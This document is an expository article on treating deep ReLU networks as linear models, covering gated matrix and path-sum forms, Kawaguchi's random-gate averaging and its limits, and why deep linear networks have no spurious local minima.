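# Treating deep ReLU networks as linear: randomisation assumptions and their limits

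## ReLU networks, gates and two meanings of "linear"

A ReLU network is a neural network that uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the function max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix of adjustable numbers, called weights, and applies the ReLU to every entry of the result. Without the ReLUs, the matrices would multiply out into a single matrix, and we could use linear algebra to answer most questions about it. The ReLUs make exact results about training or prediction error hard to get, because each hidden unit switches on or off depending on the input and on all the weights before it.

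Several lines of theory avoid the difficulty by replacing the switches, or a whole non-linear layer, with random quantities that do not depend on the input or the weights. They then solve the linear or Gaussian model that remains. How far the solution applies to a real network depends on the replacement, so it helps to write out the network exactly first.

### The network as a product of gated matrices

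Take a network with weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_L$ and no biases (the constants that practical networks usually add before each ReLU). For an input vector $x$ the output is

$$f(x) = W_L\,\sigma(W_{L-1}\,\sigma(\cdots \sigma(W_1 x)\cdots)),$$

where $\sigma$ applies the ReLU entry by entry. $L$ is the depth. The entries of the intermediate vectors are the hidden units, and the number of them in a layer is its width. No ReLU follows the last matrix.

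A hidden unit receives a number $t$, its pre-activation, and returns $t$ if $t$ is positive and 0 otherwise. That is the same as multiplying $t$ by a variable that equals 1 or 0. This variable is the unit's gate. Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, put the gates of layer $\ell$ on the diagonal of a matrix $D_\ell(x)$, with zeros elsewhere, and the network becomes

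$$f(x) = W_L\, D_{L-1}(x)\, W_{L-1} \cdots D_1(x)\, W_1\, x .$$

This formula is exact. *Unveiling the Training Dynamics of ReLU Networks through a Linear Lens* (2025) calls the product of everything in front of the final $x$ an "effective weight matrix". This matrix has the same shape as the weight matrix of a one-layer linear model, but it changes with the input.

A small case shows how. Let the network have two inputs, two hidden units and one output, with

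$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input (2, 1), the pre-activations are 2 − 1 = 1 and 2 + 2 = 4. Both gates are on, so $D_1$ is the identity and the effective matrix is $W_2 W_1 = (5,\ 4)$. The output is 5·2 + 4·1 = 14. For the input (1, 3), the pre-activations are −2 and 7, so the first gate is off and only the second hidden unit contributes. The effective matrix is 3·(1, 2) = (3, 6), and the output is 3 + 18 = 21.

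If the gates are held fixed, the network is linear in $x$. It computes $5x_1 + 4x_2$ with both gates on, $3x_1 + 6x_2$ with only the second on, $2x_1 - 2x_2$ with only the first on, and zero with both off. The network is non-linear only because the input determines which of these maps applies. Adding the two inputs above gives (3, 4), for which the first gate is off and the output is 33, whereas the separate outputs add up to 35. The difference of 2 is what the first unit contributed at (2, 1).

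Two lines through the origin, $x_1 = x_2$ and $x_1 = -2x_2$, cut the plane into four wedges, and the network uses one linear map in each. The maps agree along the boundaries, so the function bends there but stays continuous. Finkel and colleagues describe the general case, in which a network without biases has cones as its regions of constant gates and satisfies $f(\lambda x) = \lambda f(x)$ for every $\lambda \geq 0$. Stretching an input therefore never flips a gate. Biases would make the pieces affine, meaning linear plus a constant.

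Alexandr and Montúfar (2025) point out in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* that the number of regions in a deep network can be exponential in its number of weights. But the linear maps on these regions constrain one another because they share the same weights. In the small network, for example, the map for "both on" is the sum of the maps for "first on" and "second on": (5, 4) = (2, −2) + (3, 6).

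The gates also depend on the weights. If the entry −1 in $W_1$ changes to −3, the first pre-activation at (2, 1) falls from 1 to −1, so the gate switches off and the output drops from 14 to 12. This can happen to any unit on any example during training, so a theory that treats the gates as constants, or as coin flips, must address their dependence on both the input and the weights.

### The network as a sum over paths

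Multiplying out the matrices gives a second exact form. A path starts at one input coordinate, passes through one hidden unit in each layer and ends at the output. It contributes the product of its input coordinate, the weights along it and the gates along it. The product of the gates is the path gate, which equals 1 only if every unit on the path is on. For a network with one output,

$$f(x) = \sum_{p} x_{i(p)}\, A_p(x)\, v_p ,$$

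where $i(p)$ is the input coordinate at which path $p$ starts, $A_p(x)$ its path gate and $v_p$ the product of its weights. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, read the sum as an inner product of two long vectors. One holds the input coordinates times the path gates, and the other holds the weight products. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, starts from the same sum when he makes the path gates random.

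The small network has four paths:

| Path | Product of weights | Contribution at (2, 1) | Contribution at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ → unit 1 → output | 1·2 = 2 | 2·1·2 = 4 | 1·0·2 = 0 |
| $x_1$ → unit 2 → output | 1·3 = 3 | 2·1·3 = 6 | 1·1·3 = 3 |
| $x_2$ → unit 1 → output | −1·2 = −2 | 1·1·(−2) = −2 | 3·0·(−2) = 0 |
| $x_2$ → unit 2 → output | 2·3 = 6 | 1·1·6 = 6 | 3·1·6 = 18 |
| Sum | | 14 | 21 |

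The middle factor in each contribution is the path gate. The sums match the matrix calculation, as they must.

The formula has a separate term for each path, but the terms are far from independent. Both paths through unit 1 share its gate, so they switch off together. In an example from Alexandr and Montúfar with three inputs, two hidden layers of three units and three outputs, nine paths join any given input coordinate to any given output, and switching off one unit in the second hidden layer removes three of them. Different paths' weight products also share weights. A network with a 28-by-28-pixel input image, three hidden layers of 1,000 units and a single output has 784 billion paths but only about 2.8 million weights.

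For fixed gates, the sum is also a polynomial in the weights. Every term has degree $L$, with one weight from each layer, so no weight appears twice in a term. Alexandr and Montúfar call such a function multilinear. It is linear in each layer's weights when the other layers' weights are fixed, but non-linear in all the weights jointly.

### Deep linear networks and two kinds of linearisation

A deep linear network is what remains when every gate equals 1 for every input and all weights:

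$$f(x) = W_L W_{L-1} \cdots W_1\, x, \qquad L \geq 2 .$$

A deep linear network computes a function of $x$ that a single matrix could also compute. If one of its hidden layers is narrow, it can represent fewer functions than a single matrix can, because the rank of the product cannot exceed the smallest width. The weights still enter the function as a product of $L$ unknown matrices.

Alexandr and Montúfar show that if all the inputs in a dataset share one pattern of gates, the ReLU network can produce exactly the same outputs on them as a deep linear network whose widths count only the units that are on. Within one region, a ReLU network is a deep linear network with some units deleted. But a deep linear network cannot delete different units for different inputs.

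"Linearising" a network can mean something else entirely. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a survey of solvable models and limits, separate linearisation in the data, which gives the deep linear network, from linearisation in the parameters, which gives a model linear in the weights and generally non-linear in the input. To obtain the latter, one expands the network in a Taylor series around its initial weights $\theta_0$ and keeps the constant and first-order terms:

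$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^{\top}(\theta - \theta_0).$$

Training this model on squared error with small steps is a form of linear regression in which the similarity of two inputs $x$ and $x'$ is the inner product of their gradients, $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)^{\top}\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta_0)$. This function is called the neural tangent kernel. The approximation becomes accurate in certain limits. The best known is the limit of very wide layers with the usual scaling of the initial weights, where each weight hardly changes but these small changes add up to a large change in the output. Simon and colleagues note that the hidden representations hardly change either. The model therefore does not learn features, and theories built on it often overestimate how many examples a real network needs.

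The two linearisations treat the gates differently. In the small network, the derivative of the output with respect to the weight from $x_1$ into unit 1 is 2 times the gate of unit 1 times $x_1$. The parameter-linear model always uses the initial weights to compute that gate, which still switches as the input changes. A deep linear network has no gates, but its weights still multiply one another across layers. The randomisation arguments in the following sections are meant to establish linearity in the data, so results about the neural tangent kernel neither support nor refute them directly.

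### Loss surfaces and random matrices

Training searches for weights that make the loss small, where the loss measures the network's error on a set of examples $(x_i, y_i)$. Kawaguchi uses the squared error, $\tfrac12 \sum_i \lVert f(x_i) - y_i \rVert^2$. Gradient descent starts from random weights, called the initialisation, and repeatedly subtracts the gradient of the loss times a small step size. By the chain rule, the gradient contains products of weight and gate matrices like the one above. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (Dadoun, Hayou and colleagues, 2025) studies these products because they appear in the gradient. If the weights are badly scaled, the products grow or shrink exponentially with depth, and training diverges or stalls.

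The loss landscape is the surface formed by plotting the loss over all possible weights. A critical point is a point where the gradient is zero. It is a local minimum if no nearby weights give a lower loss, a global minimum if no weights anywhere do, and a saddle if the loss falls in some directions from it and rises in others. A local minimum is spurious if its loss is above the global minimum. People have traditionally worried that gradient descent can get stuck in spurious local minima.

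The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes the curvature at a point. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. The index of a critical point is the number of negative eigenvalues there. A local minimum has index 0, and a positive index means that the loss decreases in at least one direction.

The smallest deep linear network shows most of this. With one input, one hidden unit, one output and the single example $x = y = 1$, the loss is $\tfrac12(w_2 w_1 - 1)^2$. The loss is zero at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and everywhere else on the curve $w_1 w_2 = 1$, but it is ½ at the origin, halfway between those two points. It is therefore not convex, even though the network is linear in its input. The gradient also vanishes at the origin, and the Hessian there has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the origin is a saddle of index 1.

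Hessians of real networks have millions of rows, too many to study their eigenvalues one at a time. Theorists study the eigenvalue spectrum, which is the distribution of all the eigenvalues, and often model the matrix as random, with entries drawn from a probability distribution. Large random matrices have predictable spectra. For example, we can take a symmetric $n \times n$ matrix whose entries, apart from the symmetry, are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and divide it by $\sqrt{n}$. As $n$ grows, its eigenvalues fill the interval from −2 to 2 with a semicircular density, whatever the distribution of the entries.

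In *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*, Liao and Mahoney (2025) use this kind of predictability to define in general when one model can replace another. Two large random matrices differ in nearly every entry, but single numbers computed from them, such as a test error, tend to come out almost the same. Liao and Mahoney therefore call one model a high-dimensional equivalent of another if the difference between the two models' values of a chosen number $f$ tends to zero as the sample size and the input dimension grow at the same rate. The equivalence is specific to that $f$, so a replacement may predict the test error correctly and still get another property of the network wrong.

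Randomness can enter a ReLU network through its gates, its weights or its features (the outputs of a hidden layer). Kawaguchi makes the path gates random and averages over them, which leaves a fixed function of the weights and the input. Weights really are random at initialisation, and Hanin derives the behaviour of the gates from them in the fifth of the *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023). Dadoun and colleagues use independent fair-coin gates as an approximation for very wide networks. Liao and Mahoney replace non-linear features with linear ones, and other work usually also adds Gaussian noise to the linear features.

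| What is random | Assumption | What it yields | Set out by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | Every path gate is on with the same probability, independently of the input and the weights | After averaging, a deep linear network with the same weights, up to a constant factor | Kawaguchi |
| Weights | Independent weights, distributed symmetrically around zero; no biases; one fixed non-zero input | An output with the same distribution as that of a deep linear network whose units each survive a fair coin flip | *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* |
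| Features | Random hidden weights; sample size, input dimension and number of parameters all large and comparable | A linear model with the same limiting value of a chosen quantity, such as the test error | Liao and Mahoney |

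## Averaging random gates turns a ReLU network into a deep linear network

Gate averaging replaces each path gate in the sum over paths with its mean, while the input and weights stay fixed. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015) did this in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, which tried to explain why large networks reach similar losses from different random starting points. It was one step in turning the loss of a ReLU network into the energy of a spin glass, a physics model of a disordered magnet. Kawaguchi kept this step, dropped most of the others and arrived at a deep linear network instead.

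### The argument

For a network with one output, the argument starts from the exact sum over paths, in which path $p$ contributes $x_{i(p)}\,A_p(x)\,v_p$. A constant $q$ in front of the sum only rescales the output. Kawaguchi then replaces the path gates $A_p(x)$ with random variables $Z_p$ and makes two assumptions about them:

- A1p-m: every $Z_p$ is a Bernoulli variable, equal to 1 with probability $\rho$ and to 0 otherwise, and $\rho$ is the same for all paths, outputs and training examples.
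- A5u-m: the $Z_p$ are independent of the inputs and the weights.

The labels come from a list of seven assumptions behind the spin-glass result. The "m" marks the part of an assumption that concerns the network model rather than the loss.

Now fix the input and the weights and take the mean over the gates:

$$\mathbb{E}_Z[f(x)] = q\sum_p x_{i(p)}\,\mathbb{E}[Z_p]\,v_p = q\rho\sum_p x_{i(p)}\,v_p = q\rho\, W_L\cdots W_1 x .$$

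The first equality holds because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. The second uses both assumptions, that each gate has mean $\rho$ and that this mean does not depend on the input or the weights. The third collects the paths back into a matrix product. Choromanska and colleagues have the same formula for the expected output. Kawaguchi sets $q = 1/\rho$, so the factor cancels and the expected output equals that of the deep linear network with the same weights.

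He defines the loss in terms of this expected output:

$$\mathcal{L}(W) = \tfrac12\sum_i \lVert \mathbb{E}_Z[f(x_i)] - y_i\rVert^2 = \tfrac12\sum_i\lVert W_L\cdots W_1x_i - y_i\rVert^2 .$$

The right-hand side is the loss of a deep linear network, so Kawaguchi's Corollary 3.2 extends his theorem about deep linear networks to the model with random gates. In particular, under mild conditions on the data, every local minimum is a global minimum.

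This averaging does not require the gates to be independent of one another. Every $Z_p$ could be the same coin flip, switching the whole network on or off at once, without changing the expected output. Nitta (2018) points out in *Weight Initialization without Local Minima in Deep Nonlinear Neural Networks* that A5u-m is also stronger than necessary, since each gate only has to be independent of the input and the weights on its own path.

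### Real gates depend on the input and the weights

Fixing the input and the weights of a real ReLU network fixes each gate at 0 or 1. The gate's mean is then also 0 or 1, rather than some $\rho$ in between, so A5u-m fails at every input and every setting of the weights.

The small ReLU network with two hidden units and $W_2W_1 = (5,\ 4)$ outputs 14 at the input (2, 1) and 21 at (1, 3). Gate averaging without rescaling gives $14\rho$ and $17\rho$. No single $\rho$ reproduces both outputs, because the first requires $\rho = 1$ and the second requires $\rho = 21/17$, which is too large to be a probability. At (1, 3) the first hidden unit receives −2, which would contribute −4 to the output. The ReLU removes this contribution, but the linear network keeps it, scaled by $\rho$.

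A ReLU removes a contribution when its pre-activation is negative, not at random. Suppose the pre-activations in a very wide hidden layer follow a standard normal distribution. Half of the gates are on, and the average ReLU output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.40$. If we instead replace each gate with its average, $1/2$, the average output is half the average pre-activation, which is 0. Widening the layer reduces the random variation in both averages but does not close the gap between them.

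Tian (2017) works out what the dependence does to training in *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network*. In the simplest case, one ReLU unit with weights $w$ learns to copy another with fixed weights $w^*$, from $N$ inputs with a standard Gaussian distribution. If $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $w^*$, the gradient of the squared error, averaged over the inputs, is

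$$\frac{N}{2}(w - w^*) + \frac{N}{2\pi}\left(\theta\, w^* - \frac{\lVert w^*\rVert}{\lVert w\rVert}\sin\theta\; w\right).$$

The first term is the gradient for a linear unit that receives half of the inputs. With this term alone, gradient descent would always take $w$ straight to $w^*$. The second term comes from the gates. If $w$ points directly away from $w^*$, then $\theta = \pi$ and the second term is $\tfrac{N}{2}w^*$, which cancels $w^*$ from the gradient. Gradient descent then shrinks $w$ towards zero without changing its direction, because the two units are never on for the same input. Tian proves that small random starting weights lead to $w^*$ with a probability of at least slightly under one half, whereas the linear unit reaches $w^*$ from any starting point. Tian objects that units sharing an input are highly dependent, so treating their gates as independent may lead to misleading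 conclusions.

The gates could be random because the inputs or the weights are random, but then they depend on those inputs or weights. If the weights are random, we also can no longer vary them freely to examine a loss surface. Random weights do make the gates behave like independent coin flips for a single input at initialisation, but this only describes the network before training. *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2020) suggests treating the activation function itself as random, and the results as averages over an ensemble of such networks. This makes the assumption true by definition, but the networks in the ensemble are no longer ReLU networks.

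Baskerville and colleagues call the gate assumption "perhaps the least palatable" of those they use, and they checked one of its consequences. If each gate were on independently with the same probability, every unit would be on for nearly the same fraction of inputs, and every input would switch on nearly the same fraction of units. With 10,000 inputs and a probability of ½, the fraction of inputs for which a unit is on would vary across units with a standard deviation of 0.005.

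They measured both fractions in a five-layer fully connected network and in a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image. Each network had either random weights or weights trained to at least 97% test accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and received either MNIST digits or Gaussian noise as input. In the ReLU networks, the fraction of units that an input switched on varied little from input to input, except when the trained fully connected network received noise. The fraction of inputs that switched on a given unit varied widely from unit to unit, except when the fully connected network had random weights and received noise. Baskerville and colleagues conclude that the assumption is less unreasonable than it sounds for untrained weights, but that some realistic networks clearly violate it.

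A network could pass this test and still violate A5u-m. If each unit were on for exactly half of the inputs, all the fractions would match, but each gate would still be a fixed function of the input.

### Paths share units

A1p-m specifies the probability that each path is on but not how the paths depend on one another. Baskerville and colleagues also assume that the path variables are independent and identically distributed. The path variables cannot be independent, even if the gates of the individual units are, because many paths run through the same unit.

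In a network with three hidden layers whose unit gates are independent and each on with probability ½, a path passes through three hidden units, so it is on with probability 1/8. Two paths that differ in a single hidden unit pass through four distinct hidden units between them, so both are on with probability 1/16. If the path gates were independent, this probability would be 1/8 · 1/8 = 1/64. Given that one of these paths is on, the other is on with probability ½, compared with 1/8 under independence.

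*On the energy landscape of deep networks* (2015) derives a spin-glass model from sparse networks, in which most weights are zero. In these networks, the probability that a path is on concentrates around one value, but the path gates still depend on one another because of the layers above.

The dependence does not change the mean output, but it does change the variance. In the small network at (2, 1), the four paths would contribute 4, 6, −2 and 6 with all gates on. If the four path gates were independent fair coins, the output would have mean 7 and variance (16 + 36 + 4 + 36)/4 = 23. If the two unit gates were independent fair coins instead, the paths would switch in pairs that contribute 2 and 12. The mean would still be 7, but the variance would be (4 + 144)/4 = 37.

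Independent path gates can understate the variance by much more. In a network with one hidden layer, 784 inputs and equal contributions from all paths, they understate it by a factor of 784.

### The average loss contains a variance term

This problem does not affect Corollary 3.2 because Kawaguchi's loss contains only the mean output. But that loss is unusual because it averages the output over the gates before comparing it with the target, so a random network that is wrong on every draw of the gates can have a loss of zero if its errors cancel.

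The more natural quantity is the average of the loss over the gates. To compare the two for a single output, write the error as $f - y = (f - \mathbb{E}_Z f) + (\mathbb{E}_Z f - y)$ and square it. The cross term has mean zero, which leaves

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_Z\big[(f-y)^2\big] = \tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}_Z f - y\big)^2 + \tfrac12\operatorname{Var}_Z(f).$$

Kawaguchi's loss is the first term on the right. The missing variance, with $q = 1/\rho$, is

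$$\operatorname{Var}_Z(f) = \frac{1}{\rho^2}\sum_{p,p'} \operatorname{Cov}(Z_p, Z_{p'})\, x_{i(p)}\,x_{i(p')}\,v_p\,v_{p'} ,$$

where the covariances measure how strongly each pair of paths switches together. If the path gates were independent of one another, this would reduce to $\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\sum_p x_{i(p)}^2 v_p^2$.

The difference appears even with a single path. Let $x = y = 1$ and $\rho = \tfrac12$, and let $w$ be the product of the weights on the path. The output $2Zw$ equals $2w$ or 0 with equal probability, so its mean is $w$ and its variance is $w^2$.

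| $w$ | Loss of the average output, $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ | Average loss, $\tfrac12(w-1)^2 + \tfrac12 w^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Kawaguchi's loss is zero at $w = 1$, even though the network outputs either 0 or 2 there and is always wrong by 1. The network's average loss at that point is ½, the same as for a network that always outputs 0. The average loss is smallest at $w = \tfrac12$, where it is ¼. For general $\rho$, the minimum is at $w = \rho$ and equals $(1-\rho)/2$. With three hidden layers of fair-coin gates, $\rho$ is 1/8 and the lowest average loss is 7/16, only slightly below the ½ at $w = 0$.

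In this example the average loss has no spurious local minimum either, even if $w$ is a product of several weights. But in larger networks the variance depends on the separate paths, not just on the product of the matrices. Two hidden units that contribute 1 and −1 cancel in the deep linear network, but both add to the variance if their gates are independent. Kawaguchi's theorem about deep linear networks therefore does not cover the average loss.

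Width can make the variance small. If $n$ units with independent gates each contribute $1/n$ to the output on average, the variance is $(1-\rho)/(\rho n)$. The two losses are then close at weights that spread the output evenly over many units, but not at every setting of the weights. Width also doesn't remove the dependence of real gates on their pre-activations, which shifts the mean.

Dropout is a training method in which the gates really are random. During training it switches off units at random, and *ASNI* (2019) describes it as a case of multiplicative noise, with random masks that are independent and identically distributed. The masks are also independent of the inputs and the weights, so dropout satisfies the counterpart of A5u-m for units. But dropout minimises the average loss over the masks. In a linear network with one hidden layer, where each unit survives with probability $r$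 and the survivors' outputs are divided by $r$, this adds the penalty

$$\frac{1-r}{2r}\sum_j w_{2,j}^2\,(w_{1,j}\cdot x)^2$$

to the squared error on each example. Here $w_{1,j}$ contains the weights into unit $j$, and $w_{2,j}$ is the weight out of it. The penalty discourages the network from relying on a few units with large contributions. Kawaguchi's loss corresponds to dropout without this penalty, which is to say no dropout at all.

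Choromanska and colleagues do average the loss rather than the output, but they choose losses for which this makes little difference. For the absolute error, they set the labels to the largest and smallest values that the averaged output can take, so within that range the error never changes sign and the loss is linear in the output. For the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1 - yf)$, they treat the maximum as one more random switch, independent of the output. The mean of a linear function depends only on the mean of its input, so no variance term appears. However, Kawaguchi notes that the targets disappear from the resulting loss, so its value doesn't depend on what the network is supposed to learn.

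It is easy to overlook whether the mean is inside or outside the square. In the abstract for the conference proceedings, Kawaguchi says the result is about "an expected loss function", which could equally refer to the average loss. Nitta restates the model with the mean outside the square but then calculates only the mean output, which is not enough to derive Corollary 3.2 for that loss.

### The open problem of removing the assumptions

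Choromanska and colleagues wrote that the connection to spin glasses relies on "a number of possibly unrealistic assumptions". They defended assuming independent inputs on every path by saying that, to their knowledge, no theory of how such networks optimise existed with or without that assumption. They also reported that trained networks, despite their strong dependencies, behaved much like the simulated spin glasses. In the same year, Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015) asked in *Open Problem*, presented to the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), whether some of the assumptions could be dropped to establish a stronger connection between the two models.

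Kawaguchi's paper was a partial answer. It uses only the model parts of two of the seven assumptions, but it gives up the connection to spin glasses and proves a result about deep linear networks instead. Kawaguchi calls the independence of gates and inputs unrealistic, says that his theory "does not yet directly apply to the practical situation", and leaves the two remaining assumptions to future work. He also draws a weaker conclusion, without assuming random gates, that any bad local minima in a ReLU network must come from its non-linearity, since deep linear networks have none.

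Kawaguchi defended this kind of simplification in an informal memo, *On Deep Learning* (2016). Other theories of local minima assumed many more parameters than a network should need, and he thought it unproductive to argue about which assumption was more reasonable, because both were "meant to be unreasonable in different ways". He added that saddles, plateaus and badly conditioned curvature can still make training hard when there are no poor local minima.

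The reviewers at NIPS (2016), the machine learning conference that published the paper, disagreed about the non-linear result. One found its assumption implausible but carefully discussed, and thought the result was stronger than earlier work. Another wrote that assumptions such as A5u would have to be removed before the problem could be considered solved. A third, who claimed expert knowledge of the area, found it "a bit misleading to claim something about non-linear networks" under assumptions that make the network linear. This objection seems right about the corollary, since the ReLU does not appear in its loss. But the reviewer also described the output as linear in the parameters, which is wrong because the output depends on a product of weight matrices.

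Nobody seems to have since removed the gate assumption from the spin-glass argument. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) builds on the same approximations to analyse networks that add a layer's input to its output. Baskerville and colleagues extended the argument beyond ReLUs by approximating other activation functions with straight pieces, but they still choose the active piece at random. *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) repeats the judgement that this assumption is "perhaps the least palatable".

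### Noise without averaging

Soudry and Carmon (2016) also introduced random factors into the activations in *No bad local minima*, but they kept the gates. They objected that the spin-glass argument "requires several implausible assumptions", such as the independence of inputs and targets. Their networks use leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a fixed non-zero slope $s$ instead of setting them to zero. For each hidden unit and each training example, they multiply the slope by a random number $\epsilon$:

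$$a = \epsilon \cdot \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the pre-activation is at least } 0,\\ s & \text{if it is negative.}\end{cases}$$

The random numbers $\epsilon$ are drawn once and held fixed, not averaged over. The slope still depends on the input and the weights through the sign of the pre-activation.

Their main theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer, one output and squared error. Let $d_0$ be the number of inputs, $d_1$ the number of hidden units and $N$ the number of training examples. If $N \leq d_0 d_1$, every local minimum at which the loss is differentiable has zero training error, for all datasets and noise values outside a set of measure zero. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, 77 hidden units are enough to meet this condition.

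The proof uses the gates' piecewise constancy. Near a differentiable point, small changes to the weights do not flip any gate, so the slopes are locally constant. After absorbing the output weights into the first layer, Soudry and Carmon write the condition for a zero gradient as

$$\sum_{n=1}^N e_n\,(a_n \otimes x_n) = 0 ,$$

where $e_n$ is the error on example $n$, $a_n$ is the vector of its slopes, and $a_n \otimes x_n$ lists all products of a slope and an input coordinate. These are $d_0 d_1$ linear equations for $N$ errors. If the vectors $a_n \otimes x_n$ are linearly independent, the only solution is that every error is zero.

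The noise guarantees this independence. For any fixed sign pattern, the vectors are linearly dependent only on a set of data and noise values with measure zero. There are finitely many sign patterns, so the union of these sets also has measure zero. The result therefore holds for all weights at once, even though the weights determine the signs.

Tian lists this theorem among results that assume independent activations and describes the noise as Bernoulli. That seems too harsh, because the signs remain dependent and the theorem applies directly to continuous noise, such as Gaussian, not to on-off masks. Soudry and Carmon call their use of dropout "purely a proof strategy" and do not expect it to lower the training error on realistic data.

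The theorem requires at least as many first-layer weights as training examples, and it does not cover minima where the loss is not differentiable. For deeper networks, Soudry and Carmon fix all but the last two layers of weights at generic values. They show that every differentiable local minimum over those two layers has zero error if $N$ is at most the product of the widths of the last two hidden layers. This does not rule out bad minima when all the layers train together. The proof also fails for an ordinary ReLU, with $s = 0$, because every hidden unit can be off on some example. That example's vector $a_n \otimes x_n$ is then zero, so the equations do not constrain its error.

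## Why deep linear networks can be solved

Gate averaging would be of little use if the deep linear network it leaves behind were as hard to analyse as the ReLU network. It is much easier, because its weights affect the output only through the product $M = W_L \cdots W_1$. If the columns of $X$ are the training inputs and the columns of $Y$ are the targets, the squared-error loss is

$$g(W_L\cdots W_1), \qquad g(M) = \tfrac12 \lVert MX - Y\rVert^2 .$$

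The function $g$ is the loss of ordinary linear regression, which is convex. The deep problem is non-convex only because $M$ is split into factors, so we can study how this split changes a problem with a known solution.

The factors also have many symmetries. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves $M$ unchanged. Because of these symmetries, certain combinations of the weights stay constant throughout training.

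### Local minima and saddles

Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that linear networks with one hidden layer have no spurious local minima under squared error. As Kawaguchi restates their result, it requires equally many inputs and outputs, a hidden layer narrower than both, invertible matrices $XX^\top$ and $XY^\top$, and distinct eigenvalues for

$$\Sigma = YX^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}XY^\top .$$

The eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ measure how much the best linear prediction of the targets varies in different directions. Baldi and Hornik conjectured that the result also holds for deeper networks.

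Kawaguchi's Theorem 2.3 settles the conjecture. It assumes that $XX^\top$ and $XY^\top$ have full rank, that there are no more outputs than inputs, and that the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$ are distinct. The depth and the widths can be anything. Under these conditions:

- The loss is neither convex nor concave.
- Every local minimum is a global minimum.
- Every other critical point is a saddle.
- The Hessian at a saddle has a negative eigenvalue if the product of the matrices between the first and the last has rank equal to the smallest hidden width.

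With one hidden layer there are no matrices in between, so the last condition always holds. With two or more hidden layers, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue at some saddles.

Networks with a single unit per layer show the difference. The two-weight loss $\tfrac12(w_2w_1 - 1)^2$ has a saddle of index 1 at the origin. With one more layer, the loss is $\tfrac12(w_3w_2w_1 - 1)^2$, and all its second derivatives vanish at the origin. The origin is still a saddle, since the loss falls when all three weights increase together, but this can't be detected from the Hessian there. The region around the origin is also flatter, so gradient descent can be very slow there. If every weight is 0.01, each partial derivative is about −0.01 in the two-weight network and −0.0001 in the three-weight network.

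*The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020), an overview of this literature, treats the linear results as early, "though not strong", evidence that practical networks also have no bad local minima.

### Why splitting a matrix creates no bad minima

Kawaguchi's proof relies on the second derivatives of the loss. He notes that a zero gradient and a Hessian without negative eigenvalues are not enough to identify a minimum in a deep network, because the bad saddles satisfy both conditions.

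Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, found a shorter argument for networks without a bottleneck. Take two layers, with a hidden layer at least as wide as the input, and let $G$ be the gradient of $g$ at $M = W_2W_1$. By the chain rule, the gradients for the two layers vanish when

$$G\,W_1^\top = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_2^\top G = 0 .$$

If $W_1$ has full rank, the first equation implies $G = 0$. Since $g$ is convex, $M$ is then a global minimum.

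If $W_1$ does not have full rank, there is a direction $u$ in the hidden layer that $W_1$ never reaches, so $u^\top W_1 = 0$. We can add $\delta\, w u^\top$ to $W_2$, for any vector $w$, without changing the product. If the original weights were a local minimum and $\delta$ is small enough, the new weights are a local minimum too, because they have the same loss and lie within the same neighbourhood. The second equation must therefore also hold for them:

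$$(W_2 + \delta\, w u^\top)^\top G = 0 .$$

Subtracting the original equation leaves $\delta\, u\,(w^\top G) = 0$ for every $w$, so $G = 0$. For more layers, Laurent and von Brecht repeat this step one layer at a time.

The argument does not apply to saddles. At the origin of the two-weight network, changing $w_2$ from 0 to $\delta$ leaves the product at zero but makes the derivative with respect to $w_1$ equal to $-\delta$. The new point is not critical, so the loss can fall from there.

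The proof uses only the convexity and differentiability of $g$ and makes no assumptions about the data, so it covers the logistic and cross-entropy losses as well as squared error. Every hidden layer must be at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output. The result can fail if $g$ is not differentiable. Laurent and von Brecht give a counterexample with one input, one hidden unit, two outputs, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the convex loss $|z_1| + \max(1 - z_2, 0) - 1$. At $W_1 = 0$ and $W_2 = (1, 0)^\top$ the loss is 0 and no small change to the weights lowers it, but the global minimum is −1.

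Lu and Kawaguchi (2017), in *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima*, handle narrow hidden layers under squared error. They compare the deep network with a single matrix $R$ whose rank cannot exceed the smallest width. They move any local minimum of the deep problem, without changing its loss, to a nearby one where the product has the largest rank allowed. Around such a point, every small permitted change in $R$ corresponds to small changes in the factors, so a local minimum of the deep problem gives a local minimum of the single-matrix problem, which they show has no spurious minima. The proof requires $X$ and $Y$ to have full row rank but drops the condition on the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$. *Depth creates no more spurious local minima* (2019) removes the remaining conditions on the data for squared error.

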